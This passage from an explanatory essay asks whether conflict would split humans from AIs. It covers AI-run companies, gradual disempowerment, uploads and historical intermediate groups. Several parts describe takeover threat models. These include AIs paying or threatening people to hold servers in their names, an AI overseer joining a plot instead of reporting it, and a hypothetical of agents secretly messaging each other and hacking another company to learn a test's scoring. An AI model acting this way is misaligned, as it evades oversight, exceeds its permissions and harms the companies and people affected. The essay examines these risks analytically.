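Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation better than its researchers. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do. Its best model in November 2025 made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time, and a newer model in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These results show Claude improving quickly at a skill that people had hoped would remain human, but they don't show that it has better judgment overall, because Anthropic picked moments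 when people had chosen badly.

Both companies have a commercial interest in making their models look capable, and the figures come from staff who know those models unusually well. Still, both sets of figures indicate that people remain involved in most long tasks and that the amount of work per person is growing fast.

### Why chess may mislead

The rules of chess define winning, so an engine doesn't need a human partner to set its goal. Research groups and government departments have no such rules, so someone has to decide, for example, whether a cheaper drug with more side effects is an improvement. An AI that disagrees with the people it works for is not necessarily more correct. In an Anthropic experiment in April 2026, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem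 and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

An engine can also see the whole board, while in other work much of what matters is in people's heads or in places the AI can't reach, as with the patients in Bean's study. An engine can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, but a single trial of a school reform takes years.

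These differences should keep human help useful for longer in open-ended work than in chess, but it may not stay useful forever. Chess players went from choosing moves to choosing engines, and then a program took over that choice too. Programmers have gone from writing code to reviewing it, and some now only decide which code needs review. An AI that had watched someone make thousands of decisions might predict what she wanted well enough that it rarely needed to ask her.

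Setting aims also takes fewer people than doing the work. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do what now takes 1,000. If four people could set the aims for a software firm of 40, the firm would need the other 36 only to check the agents' work or to supply knowledge the agents lacked. Once the agents became accurate enough, many of those checkers would make the code worse.

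## What keeps humans inside organisations run largely by AIs?

A company may keep people who no longer improve its results, either because its owners want a manager they can dismiss or because a regulator requires a human signature. This could affect who fights whom, because if the main rivals of the future were companies and states that each contained people and AIs, a conflict between them would have people and AIs on both sides.

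### Companies and states as the sides

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, expects power to be divided among AIs, companies, states and individual people. In a comment that is evidently his on Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on how AIs might jointly overpower humanity, he argues that AIs will mainly work for companies, which will use other AIs to keep them obedient. Each company could inspect its own AIs closely, but the AIs of rival companies would have no obvious way to inspect one another, so a general uprising would be hard to arrange. He adds that this is not necessarily safer, because nobody knows how to make such a mixture serve humanity either.

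Karnofsky answered that this assumes companies will know how to make their AIs do as intended, which is still in dispute. The commenter replied that any method AIs could use to trust one another would also help their overseers. If AIs plotted by email, for example, a human could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. That is a good point against crude plots, but an AI overseer reading the emails might join the plot instead of reporting it.

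Kulveit (2025) takes the same view of agency in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He supposes, for illustration, that individuals hold 60% of the world's agency, companies 20% and states 20%. Giving everyone a loyal AI assistant would not preserve those shares, because companies and states would have AIs too and could pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit it, because the company also relies on human brains. Its knowledge is scattered among employees who misunderstand each other, whereas AIs could share everything. Kulveit would therefore bet that uploading Google is easier than uploading a person.

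In that case organisations would be the strongest parties in a conflict, and people would matter only if they had a say in how those organisations were run. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubts they would have one. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines up to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three leading AIs. In his scenario, about ten minds would decide almost everything, and whoever controlled them would not need other humans. A war between two such companies would formally be between organisations, but the people in both might have no influence on how it started or ended.

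### What holds people in place

Ownership is the most obvious thing keeping humans inside these organisations. An AI cannot legally own shares, so every chain of ownership should end with a human who can replace the managers or close the company. But many people with pensions could not name the companies they partly own, and fund managers cast their votes for them. If AIs took over the fund managers' work, humans would still own the companies, but none of them would be giving instructions. According to Slashdot, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it implausible that AI able to replace all human labour would even go on obeying human property law.

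Legal liability keeps people in place because courts can't imprison software. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Liability can therefore keep a person in a job without giving them much control, and a company might hire people mainly to take the blame. It would need fewer of them if the law let it pay for accidents through insurance. If human supervisors cost $5 million a year in wages and delays and prevented $2 million of damage, an insured company would save money by dismissing them.

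Rules that require a human signature can also remain in force after signers stop checking what they sign. During the American foreclosure crisis, an employee of the lender GMAC testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. At 170 working hours a month, that is about one a minute, and he admitted that he did not check them. AIs would produce far more decisions to sign. A regulator could limit how many documents one person may approve in a day, but companies would press for exemptions, especially if foreign rivals had no such limit.

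Customers may want to deal with people even when machines do the work better. Thompson expects this preference to sustain jobs such as podcasting, where listeners want a human host. But it protects nurses and singers much better than accountants, and the jobs that customers see seldom involve making a company's important decisions. Such preferences can also fade. Passengers once expected an operator in every lift, and hardly anyone misses them now. Some customers may also be AIs. Rushkoff's *When AIs become consumers* describes a vision among AI billionaires of selling to AIs once too few people have wages to spend.

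*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains two ways that relying on human soldiers and police restrains a government. A government cannot badly mistreat the population from which it recruits them, because these recruits might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. In August 1991, for instance, a special KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Automated police and weapons could remove both restraints.

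The other ties depend on humans controlling enforcement. Owners can dismiss a manager, and courts can punish a company, only if somebody enforces their decisions. Humans who controlled the police could stop companies from evading a rule that requires a human signature. If AIs did the enforcing, human owners would keep their rights only as long as those AIs respected them.

Governments also need people's taxes and work. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can neglect its citizens because it depends less on what they produce. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so a state that had automated those jobs too could be considerably worse.

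### Can a company exist without human members?

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law already allows a program to run a company with no human owners. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. A founder creates an LLC with herself as the only member. She signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides and lets it continue to exist without members. Then she withdraws. The company can still own property, make contracts and sue, but the program now makes its decisions.

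Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern thinks an LLC's operating agreement can override this rule. If courts disagreed, two LLCs could each become the other's only member, so neither would be without one.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that courts would probably reject this reading, because legislators did not intend these laws to create companies without people. The law professor Lynn LoPucki thought that companies controlled by algorithms were legally possible and found this alarming. Such companies would suit criminals, because nobody can threaten a program with prison. American states also compete for company registrations, so each has a reason not to be strict. In 2021, Wyoming passed a law that lets algorithms manage LLCs, though these LLCs still have members.

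Scherer's objection seems strong as a prediction of how courts would rule, but a misaligned AI might not need Bayern to be right. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could pay or threaten people to rent servers and buy property in their own names. The property would officially belong to humans, so the authorities would find it hard to recognise the danger. An AI would have almost as much freedom in an organisation with a paid member who never interfered as in one with no members, so AIs might have their own reasons to keep a few humans in an organisation.

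### How people could lose control without leaving

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes a hypothetical company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an algorithm, because each change raises profits. An automated fund then buys the shares. Finally, the company stops selling to drivers and makes batteries for the trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Production keeps growing without any human aims guiding it.

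The pressure on companies to remove people grows as more of them do so. Suppose an order passes through five companies, and a manager at each takes a day to approve it. The order takes five days, and a company that automates its approval shortens this by only a fifth. Once four of the companies approve orders within a minute, the order takes a day and four minutes. The one remaining manager causes nearly all the delay, so the other companies have a strong reason to find another supplier. Automated companies would therefore tend to trade with one another even if none of them had a policy of avoiding humans.

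Critch, an AI safety researcher, carried this further in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one of his stories, companies buy software to help managers and find that it can replace them. The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities make deals faster than the rest and begin to trade mainly among themselves. Critch calls the result a "production web", a network of companies that can operate without outside input. People enjoy great abundance at first, but by the time they understand that the companies are not working for human welfare, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to close. Although no single person or AI planned this outcome, the companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

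Human owners might not object at the time, because their dividends would be rising. They might also lose the ability to check what they owned. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. If students think AIs will soon do all auditing, few will become auditors, and an owner who later grows suspicious may have to rely on another AI for the audit.

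Markets can already move faster than the people responsible for them can react. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and contributed to a 15-minute fall that cost the American stock market about $1 trillion, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Share prices mostly recovered the same day. If an economy drifted slowly away from human aims, its owners would have no such obvious moment to step in.

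Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than before but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Wages connect people to the economy both as workers, who earn them, and as consumers, who spend them. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If wages disappeared, much of that spending would too, unless people owned capital or received an income from the government.

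### Objections to the story

Alexander himself objects that the first companies had to sell to people and the next ones had to sell to those companies, so every chain should lead back to a human customer. He suggests that humans should likewise be the "stockholders of last resort", though he adds "is this right?" in brackets. He does imagine an exception in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel, so the two could trade for ever without any other customers. But he sees no reason for anyone to finance such a loop deliberately.

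He thinks small errors might add up instead. If each company served the aims of the previous one 99% faithfully, and the losses compounded, the hundredth company in a chain would be only 37% faithful to the original human customer (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 95%, the figure would be 0.6%. In a real economy, errors might partly cancel out, and customers who received the wrong goods would complain. Those complaints work best at correcting companies near the consumer, and might have little effect on a mine a hundred contracts away.

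A commenter on Critch's post asked where the harm comes from. A company whose AIs served its shareholders faithfully could automate just as completely, join the same network and be about as efficient. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain why a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Critch's story works only if loyal AIs are slower or more expensive than others, or if shareholders cannot tell which AIs are loyal. But even companies perfectly loyal to their shareholders might harm people who own no shares, as polluting companies do now.

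One of Alexander's readers argued that the economy can automate only as fast as humans put AIs in charge, so humans would have many chances to refuse. But a board that refused would have to accept lower profits, and its competitors might buy the company. Alexander himself does not expect an ascended economy, because he thinks superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

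Alexander also expects that any uploads in such an economy would be altered until they were "effectively inhuman". Robin Hanson objected in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander can't see people who concentrate on their work as human or valuable. The objection has some force if the workers are uploads who still care about their lives, but an economy of unfeeling programs would still be pointless.

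Critics also doubt that people would be so passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for considering feedback that speeds up disempowerment but ignoring feedback that would slow it down. Workers have often resisted new machines, from the English Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Today's threatened workers include many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union better placed than the United States to cushion job losses.

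He thinks two hostile blocs might form if resistance grew. "AI-loyalists" would include the owners of AI companies and everyone whose job depended on them, while their opponents would be people who had lost work or independence. The blocs would again divide humans, this time by whether they depended on AI for a living.

Jedlička is right that people would probably fight back, but his examples are less encouraging about whether they would succeed. British soldiers helped to put down the Luddites, and mechanisation continued. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Both views could be right if the outcome depends on when people resist. A general strike could work while companies still needed workers and the police were human, but it might achieve nothing ten years later.

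The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho takes a position between them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he describes AI concentrating the world's wealth and breaking democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very serious outcome. He allows that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Nobody has the data to settle how likely each outcome is, because no large economy has yet run without most of its workers.

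### If the AIs act without the people

The AIs in an organisation might also act without involving its people. Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of 1,000 AI agents that are supposed to work separately. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and 600 of them break into another company's computers before anyone notices.

Such a break-in would show that the company had lost control of its agents, but it would be much weaker evidence about their loyalty. They might only have been trying to find out how the company scored the test. In that case they would have acted dishonestly, like a student who burgles the examiner's office, but to pursue something close to the task the company had given them and not to serve a rival.

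The number of agents could also be misleading. If they were copies of one model and had read the same messages, 600 agents would not have made 600 independent decisions. The 400 that did not take part might have refused or had no opportunity.

The agents all worked for one company, so the break-in doesn't show whether AIs from different companies would combine against their owners. The victim would probably sue the company because it could not sue the agents, so the law would still treat the company's people and AIs as one party.

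Researchers could test AI agents' loyalty directly by putting them in a simulated company and asking them to act against it. The request would come from a copy of the same model, a rival company's AI or a human competitor, depending on the trial. Agents that helped only their own copies would threaten the company that ran them, but would not yet be part of a general alliance of AIs. If they helped any AI but refused the human, a conflict might divide humans from AIs even though every organisation had begun with both.

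## What makes a being belong to the human side: substrate, descent or values?

Whether a conflict divides humans from AIs depends partly on who counts as human. Hardly anyone has to ask this at present, because every person has a living human brain and human parents, and nearly everyone shares some basic concerns, such as staying alive and looking after a few other people. With uploads and implants, a being could have some of these characteristics without the others, so people would have to decide which ones mattered.

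Under a substrate criterion, a being belongs to the human side if its mind runs on a living human brain. Under a descent criterion, it belongs if it comes from humans, whether by birth, by copying or, on some accounts, by learning from them. Under a values criterion, it belongs if it wants roughly what humans want, or what they would want after careful thought.

### Brains, chips and consciousness

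The best argument for substrate is that computer chips might not support consciousness. Scott Alexander points out in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. If only a few kinds of information processing produce experience, a civilisation of machines could be intelligent and productive without any of its members feeling anything, which he thinks might be a total loss.

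Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, makes the worry more specific. It holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not on the program it runs. Because an ordinary computer is built very differently from a brain, the theory implies that a perfect emulation running on one would have almost no experience, even though it would describe its feelings just as the original person did. The theory is highly controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

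David Chalmers imagines a man whose neurons are gradually replaced with chips, to argue that chips could support consciousness. If each chip did exactly the job of the neuron it replaced, the man would go on describing colours and pains as before. But if chips can't support consciousness, his experience must fade or vanish at some point without his noticing, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Supporters of Tononi's integrated information theory accept that this could happen, so the argument doesn't settle the matter.

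Even if only living tissue can be conscious, having a living brain is not enough to put a being on the human side. Crows have living brains, and most people who worry about machines without feelings inheriting the Earth would not want crows to inherit it instead. A defender of substrate needs another reason to favour humans over crows.

### Williams on loyalty to one's species

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends favouring humans in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). Some critics think this is like racism, because both prefer "one of us" for no relevant reason. Williams agrees that humans have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, but only because the universe has no point of view. Humans are more important to humans, and he thinks that is enough to justify the preference. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without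 first asking how intelligent or self-aware the victims are. He argues that "it's a human being" works as a reason by itself, whereas racists who had to justify themselves usually made false claims about other people's minds or morals.

To show what this loyalty involves, Williams imagines the arrival of benevolent aliens who are better than humans at running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly remove human prejudices, along with some of human culture. Some people would collaborate on principle, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". He thinks the resisters would be appealing to a loyalty that people already act on all the time but seldom need to name, because no other animal can argue back.

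Someone who accepted only reasons that any rational being could share might have to agree even to humanity's removal, if the aliens concluded that this would make the universe better. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left to ask at that point.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Savulescu imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon. Savulescu thinks nobody would care much, so species can't be what matters. Grau answers that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's, and that both halves of the population would still be human in the everyday sense.

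That answer supports Williams but weakens the case for substrate. If neighbours who turn out to be silicon are still human, silicon doesn't exclude anyone, and an upload might qualify too. Williams defends loyalty to humans without settling who counts as human. He could leave this open because his aliens plainly came from somewhere else, but an uploaded engineer could join the resisters in calling on people to "Defend humanity".

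### Hanson's "mind children"

Robin Hanson argues in his Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* that AIs are literally our descendants. He uses the word "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human culture, including friendship, music, markets and law, and AIs that build other AIs will tend to pass it on.

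Hanson compares stopping AI to banning people from leaving Earth for fear that those in space would one day outnumber those at home. Since there are no space people yet, he sees no reason to take Earth's side against them. He thinks it is an evolutionary mistake to be hostile to one's own descendants, however strange they are.

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson explains fear of AI as partiality towards one's own kind. People who strongly favour their own race or sex tend to think worse of outsiders and to believe that each group has a fixed essence. He sees the same pattern in people who fear AI. They expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at uniting against humans, and they put less value on whatever AIs might experience. Because these beliefs occur together, Hanson sees them as evidence of underlying partiality.

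This is weak evidence, because the beliefs could go together for another reason. An engineer who concluded that no training method reliably makes an AI honest would also expect AIs to deceive people and hide plans for a revolt, whether or not she disliked strangers. Hanson himself accepts that seeing differences can cause partiality, just as partiality can cause people to see differences.

Cultural descent is also much more diluted than descent by birth. Suppose a language model learns from 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), including the 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens, that one woman has published. She supplied about one part in 115 million of its training text, whereas her daughter has half her DNA. If the model is her descendant, it is also the descendant of everyone else whose writing it learned from. Hanson could say that it descends from humanity as a whole. But people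 did not evolve an instinct to favour the heirs of humanity as a whole, so his appeal to evolution would lose most of its force.

Besides, descendants can be dangerous. Hanson writes that future generations of biological humans might also deceive their elders, then seize their property and perhaps their lives. People may be glad that their descendants will inherit their property and still object to being killed for it.

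### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on Hanson's complaint was discussed earlier, agrees that people have often mistaken those who were merely different for murderers. But some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob likes murder and you don't, you can reasonably dread his gaining power, however much else you have in common. Carlsmith also points out that Yudkowsky and others who fear AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of machines and don't object to minds being made of silicon. They fear minds with different goals that would kill people to achieve them.

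Hanson expects early AIs to share many human values because companies will build them to fill human jobs. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer human values from fitting into the economy. A job only requires the right behaviour at work, and a spy in an embassy kitchen may cook as well as a loyal cook for years. Hanson also relies on law and competition to keep the peace, but Carlsmith doubts that legal penalties would still restrain AIs once they had most of the physical force.

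Hanson's other defence is that human values will change beyond recognition even without AI. Carlsmith accepts this for the sake of argument but concludes that it doesn't make AIs any less worrying. If our distant descendants would otherwise create a world we would find worthless even after full reflection, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence their values too.

Carlsmith tests the point on the ancient Greeks. Perhaps Aristotle could have come to see that slavery is wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson thinks reason played only a modest part in past changes of values. If Hanson is right, the Greeks might be horrified by the modern world even after hearing every argument for it, and their example would be a warning. Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what later generations will care about.

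A test based on values can allow for change by asking how the values changed. The paper *species identity* suggests accepting successors whose values are "developments of our values", even if they no longer want what we want. A woman who gives up meat after years of thought has developed her values, but a woman whose captors drug her until she obeys them has not. The test is harder to apply to whole societies, because their values have usually changed through both persuasion and force.

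A reader of Hanson's post suspected that Hanson and his opponents had different kinds of AI in mind. Hanson pictures AIs with beliefs and values of their own, while his opponents picture a process that optimises without valuing anything, such as automated factories making self-driving cars in a world without people. If the opponents are right, AIs would have no values to compare with ours.

Alexander would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, existed as separate individuals and cared about things like art and philosophy. He would still fight an alien fleet that met all these conditions but came to kill everyone. In his view, the aliens' willingness to take life and property would show that they were less superior than they thought.

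### Five test cases

The table applies each criterion to five beings. Its entries for the faithful upload describe her just after she is made, because her values could drift later.

| | Substrate | Descent | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful upload | No | Yes | Yes |
| Upload edited for obedience | No | Yes | Depends on whom she obeys |
| Language model trained on human writing | No | Yes, if culture counts | Depends on what its training produced |
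| Person whose implant makes most decisions | Yes | Yes | Depends on the implant |
| Unaugmented human who wants humanity replaced | Yes | Yes | No |

Substrate works least well as a criterion for the faithful upload and the person with the implant. If the uploaded engineer discovered that a misaligned AI planned to poison a city's water through a man whose implant it controlled, a strict substrate rule would put her on the AI's side and him on the human side. Hardly anyone who favours substrate would follow that rule in practice, because they would listen to the engineer and keep the man away from the waterworks.

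Defenders of substrate might try to reclassify the man by saying that his mind no longer runs on his brain. Alexander thinks that truly merging with an AI would mean rewiring the brain until it was unclear in what sense it was still the person's own. But defenders of substrate would then have to say how much of a mind can move onto a chip before its owner stops being human, and there is no obvious percentage.

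Language models are the hardest case for the descent criterion. A company could take two copies of a model that had learned from the same human writing, then train one to protect people and the other to kill them. Both would have the same cultural ancestry, so descent would put both on the human side. Hanson could answer that a murderous son is still a son. That is true, but his parents would not trust him with weapons. The edited upload raises the same difficulty. She descends directly from the engineer, but that would not stop her from opening the gates to an attacker if her owner told her to.

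The hardest case for the values criterion is a human who wants humanity replaced. Some people come fairly close to this view. According to press reports that Alexander quotes, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to digital life. The effective accelerationists, who want to speed up AI, professed "no affinity for biological humans" on a website that the same essay quotes. Being indifferent to the species is different from wanting anyone dead, but even a man who openly hoped for human extinction would be entitled to a doctor when he was ill. Placing him outside the human side therefore seems wrong as a guide to how others should treat him, even if it seems right as a guide to what he might do.

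The values criterion would also exclude newborn babies, who have hardly any values yet, and that would be just as odd. If an AI cared about people more than most people do, it would count as a better member of the human side than they are. Some defenders of the criterion would welcome that result, but many would be reluctant to give the AI the right to vote.

### Concern, trust and alliance

All these answers fail for a similar reason. People use "the human side" to settle three different questions: who deserves moral concern, who can be trusted, and who will fight alongside whom. These questions can have different answers even when no hybrids are involved. A baby deserves moral concern but can't be trusted with responsibilities. Pilots trust an autopilot without owing it anything. Cavalry horses fought alongside soldiers in wars that meant nothing to them.

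Moral concern depends largely on whether a being can suffer or have a life that goes well. Substrate matters here as evidence, because we are more certain that living brains support experience than that chips do. Williams would add that humans may give one another extra weight. The edited upload, if she is conscious, might deserve special help as the victim of a serious wrong, even though nobody should rely on her.

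Whether to trust a being depends on what it wants, so values are the right criterion for trust, but others have to be able to check them. A language model trained on millions of descriptions of kindness can describe kindness well whether or not it is kind. How easily someone else can change a being's values also matters. An upload is much easier to edit from a distance than a brain, which is a better reason to distrust uploads than the fact that chips are not neurons.

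Alliances depend on power, interests and law as well as on character. If a government adopted the substrate rule and started switching off uploads' computers, even faithful uploads would have a reason to defend the data centres, and AIs they distrusted might be the only allies available. The rule would then have created the alliance it was meant to guard against. Williams also separates membership from allegiance in his last question. He asks human beings which side they are on, which would be pointless if being human already settled the matter.

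### Loyalty to living people or to the species

Someone who sides with humans still has to decide which humans to be loyal to. Matthew Barnett distinguishes the people now alive from the human species, which includes all their possible genetic descendants. He feels much more loyal to the people now alive. He says that if he admitted future beings to his coalition for practical reasons, he would have a stronger reason to admit AIs than future biological humans, because the AIs will probably be far more powerful. However, he doesn't base morality on such calculations, and sees it mostly as an expression of his own preferences.

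Loyalty to living people and loyalty to the species can lead to different policies on AI. Barnett argues that getting AI sooner could speed up medicine and save old people who would otherwise die, although he accepts that this has to be weighed against safety. Suppose AI medicine would prevent 30 million deaths a year, roughly half of the present total. A year's delay would then cost 30 million lives. For someone who counts only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by at least

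30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

Someone who also counts 792 billion people who might live later would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.004 points. Both calculations treat every death as equally bad. Two people who agree on every fact about AI and are both wholly on humanity's side could therefore still disagree about whether to slow it down.

Loyalty to living people would cover an upload only if she is the same person as the woman whose brain was scanned. If scanning killed that woman and produced someone new, this loyalty wouldn't cover the upload, just as it wouldn't cover a child born after the scan. The upload might still belong to the human side by descent or values.

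People who work on preserving bodies for later revival mostly think the person would survive as an emulation. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, asked 22 of them whether the best possible emulation would be a genuine revival, with continuity of experience. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, five (23%) at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure. The group is small and has a stake in the answer, since many of its members have spent over a decade on a project that might depend on it. Fewer than half of those invited took part.

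Other groups are more divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of cryonicists thought an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a newer survey of philosophers on the body-copying machine that Shulman discussed. In that survey, 40% thought the person dies and 35% thought the person survives, whereas survival had been slightly ahead in 2009.

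Asking an upload whether it belongs to the human side would not help, because it would repeat what the person believed before the scan. One of the 22 practitioners observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. An emulated sceptic would be unhappy to learn what had happened.

### How ordinary people judge mind uploading

Voters and officials might decide the standing of uploads before philosophers agree on it. Psychologists have begun to study how people react to uploading. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) gave 952 people in four studies a story about a scientist who uploads himself. In the original version, he injects tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each one to a computer. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside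 the computer. Participants then rated how acceptable his actions were.

In one of the studies, researchers randomly assigned 160 visitors at a Finnish library to read about the scientist's mind ending up in a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval did not differ measurably among the four versions, even though one used a living brain. This is only weak evidence that people care little about substrate, because with about 40 readers per version, the study could easily have missed a small difference. A chimpanzee's brain is also strange enough that it could put off someone who would have accepted a human one.

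The participants' own attitudes mattered more. Those who cared about moral purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn the scientist. Fans of science fiction tended to approve, as did people anxious about death, perhaps because they saw uploading as a way to avoid it. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues later surveyed 1,007 people for *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023). Approval was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their own lives mattered.

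All these results concern the scientist's decision to upload himself. They don't show whether participants regarded the being in the computer as a person. Someone might condemn the decision and still think deleting the upload would be murder, just as people who disapprove of cloning could accept a cloned child. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same upload to every participant and ask separately whether they would rescue her from a fire, trust her with a password and want her on their side in a war.

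The links with purity and disgust suggest that evidence of an upload's good values might not win over her strongest opponents. But few participants seem to have found the idea revolting. Their average ratings of how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were fell below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were judging a single man in a story who threatened nobody's job, and they might feel differently about a million uploads who had taken over their profession.

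## What happened to groups placed between two others in the past?

Some past groups stood between two others, as hybrids would between humans and AIs. Colonial governments often ranked people of mixed ancestry, by law or custom, below the colonizers and above the majority they ruled. Elsewhere, ethnic minorities concentrated in trade, lending or administration, known as middleman minorities, handled most dealings between landlords and peasants or between foreign and local merchants. These groups rarely prevented conflict between the populations on either side. Some changed allies several times, and others stayed loyal to a ruler who then left. Mobs attacked some of them first, but a few lived peacefully with their neighbours for centuries.

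### Free people of colour in Saint-Domingue

In 1789 Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, had about 30,000 white inhabitants, nearly as many free people of colour, and close to half a million slaves. Most free people of colour had both African and European ancestors. According to an often repeated estimate, they owned a third of the colony's plantations and a quarter of its slaves. Many of the rural police who hunted runaways were also free people of colour.

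A royal code of 1685 gave freed slaves the same rights as people born free. But from the 1760s, as the group grew richer, officials barred its members from practising law or medicine, restricted what they could wear, and forbade them to use white families' surnames. The legal line became sharper as wealth and education were making some of these families more like white planters.

When the revolution began in France, spokesmen for the free people of colour asked for equality with whites, but not an end to slavery. One of them, Julien Raimond, was an indigo planter who owned slaves. White colonists refused to grant equality. In October 1790 the merchant Vincent Ogé led about 300 men in a revolt, assuring the authorities that he did not mean to free the slaves. The colonists defeated him and executed him on the wheel. The table shows what free people of colour did as circumstances changed.

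| Years | What changed | What free people of colour did |
|---|---|---|
| 1791 | Slaves in the north rebelled, and whites still refused equality | Fought white colonists, in the west with the help of some armed slaves |
| 1792 | France gave all free men equal political rights | Mostly supported the French Republic |
| 1793–94 | The Republic abolished slavery, and Britain invaded | Split: some planters joined the British to keep their slaves, others stayed with the Republic |
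| 1799–1800 | Toussaint Louverture and André Rigaud fought for control of the colony | Many supported Rigaud, who lost |
| 1802 | Napoleon sent an army, and news came that slavery was returning to nearby Guadeloupe | Some arrived with the French, then deserted to the former slaves |

The free people of color in Saint-Domingue had reasons to side with both the planters, because of their property, and the slaves, because of their ancestry, but neither predicts when they changed sides. They mostly did so after someone had offered them a better legal position or threatened the one they had. In 1791 their leaders in the west made peace with the whites and agreed to deport the slaves who had fought beside them. Few of the deported slaves survived.

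The war of 1799 shows that a person's official category was a poor guide to their loyalty. The opposing commanders, Rigaud and Louverture, had both been free men of colour under the old laws. Rigaud was the son of a white Frenchman and a black woman, while Louverture was a black man who had been born a slave and had gained his freedom years before the revolution.

Haiti declared independence in 1804, and its new rulers had most of the remaining French killed. The constitution of 1805 declared that all Haitians would be known as black, whatever their colour, including some Polish soldiers and German settlers whom the state had accepted as citizens. The intermediate group had helped to decide who fought whom for more than a decade, but the war still ended with two sides, and the winners redefined the categories to fit them. Many of the old free families did well afterwards. Alexandre Pétion,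 one of the officers who had deserted the French, governed the south of the country until 1818.

### Anglo-Indians and reserved posts

The East India Company at first encouraged its soldiers in India to marry local women, but between 1786 and 1795 it barred the sons of Indian mothers from its higher offices and from fighting in its army. Saint-Domingue may have influenced British views. Viscount Valentia, who toured India in the following decade, warned that intermediate groups had ruined Spanish America and Saint-Domingue.

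Most people of mixed descent, or Anglo-Indians, sided with the British in the Indian rebellion of 1857. Afterwards the government needed reliable staff for its railways, telegraphs and customs houses, and it gave many of these jobs to Anglo-Indians. They usually earned more than Indians but less than officials sent from Britain, and many lived in separate railway colonies. British clubs often excluded them, and few mixed much with their Indian neighbours. Railwaymen also served in a part-time military force that the government could use against unrest, so nationalists had some reason to see them as part of the colonial state.

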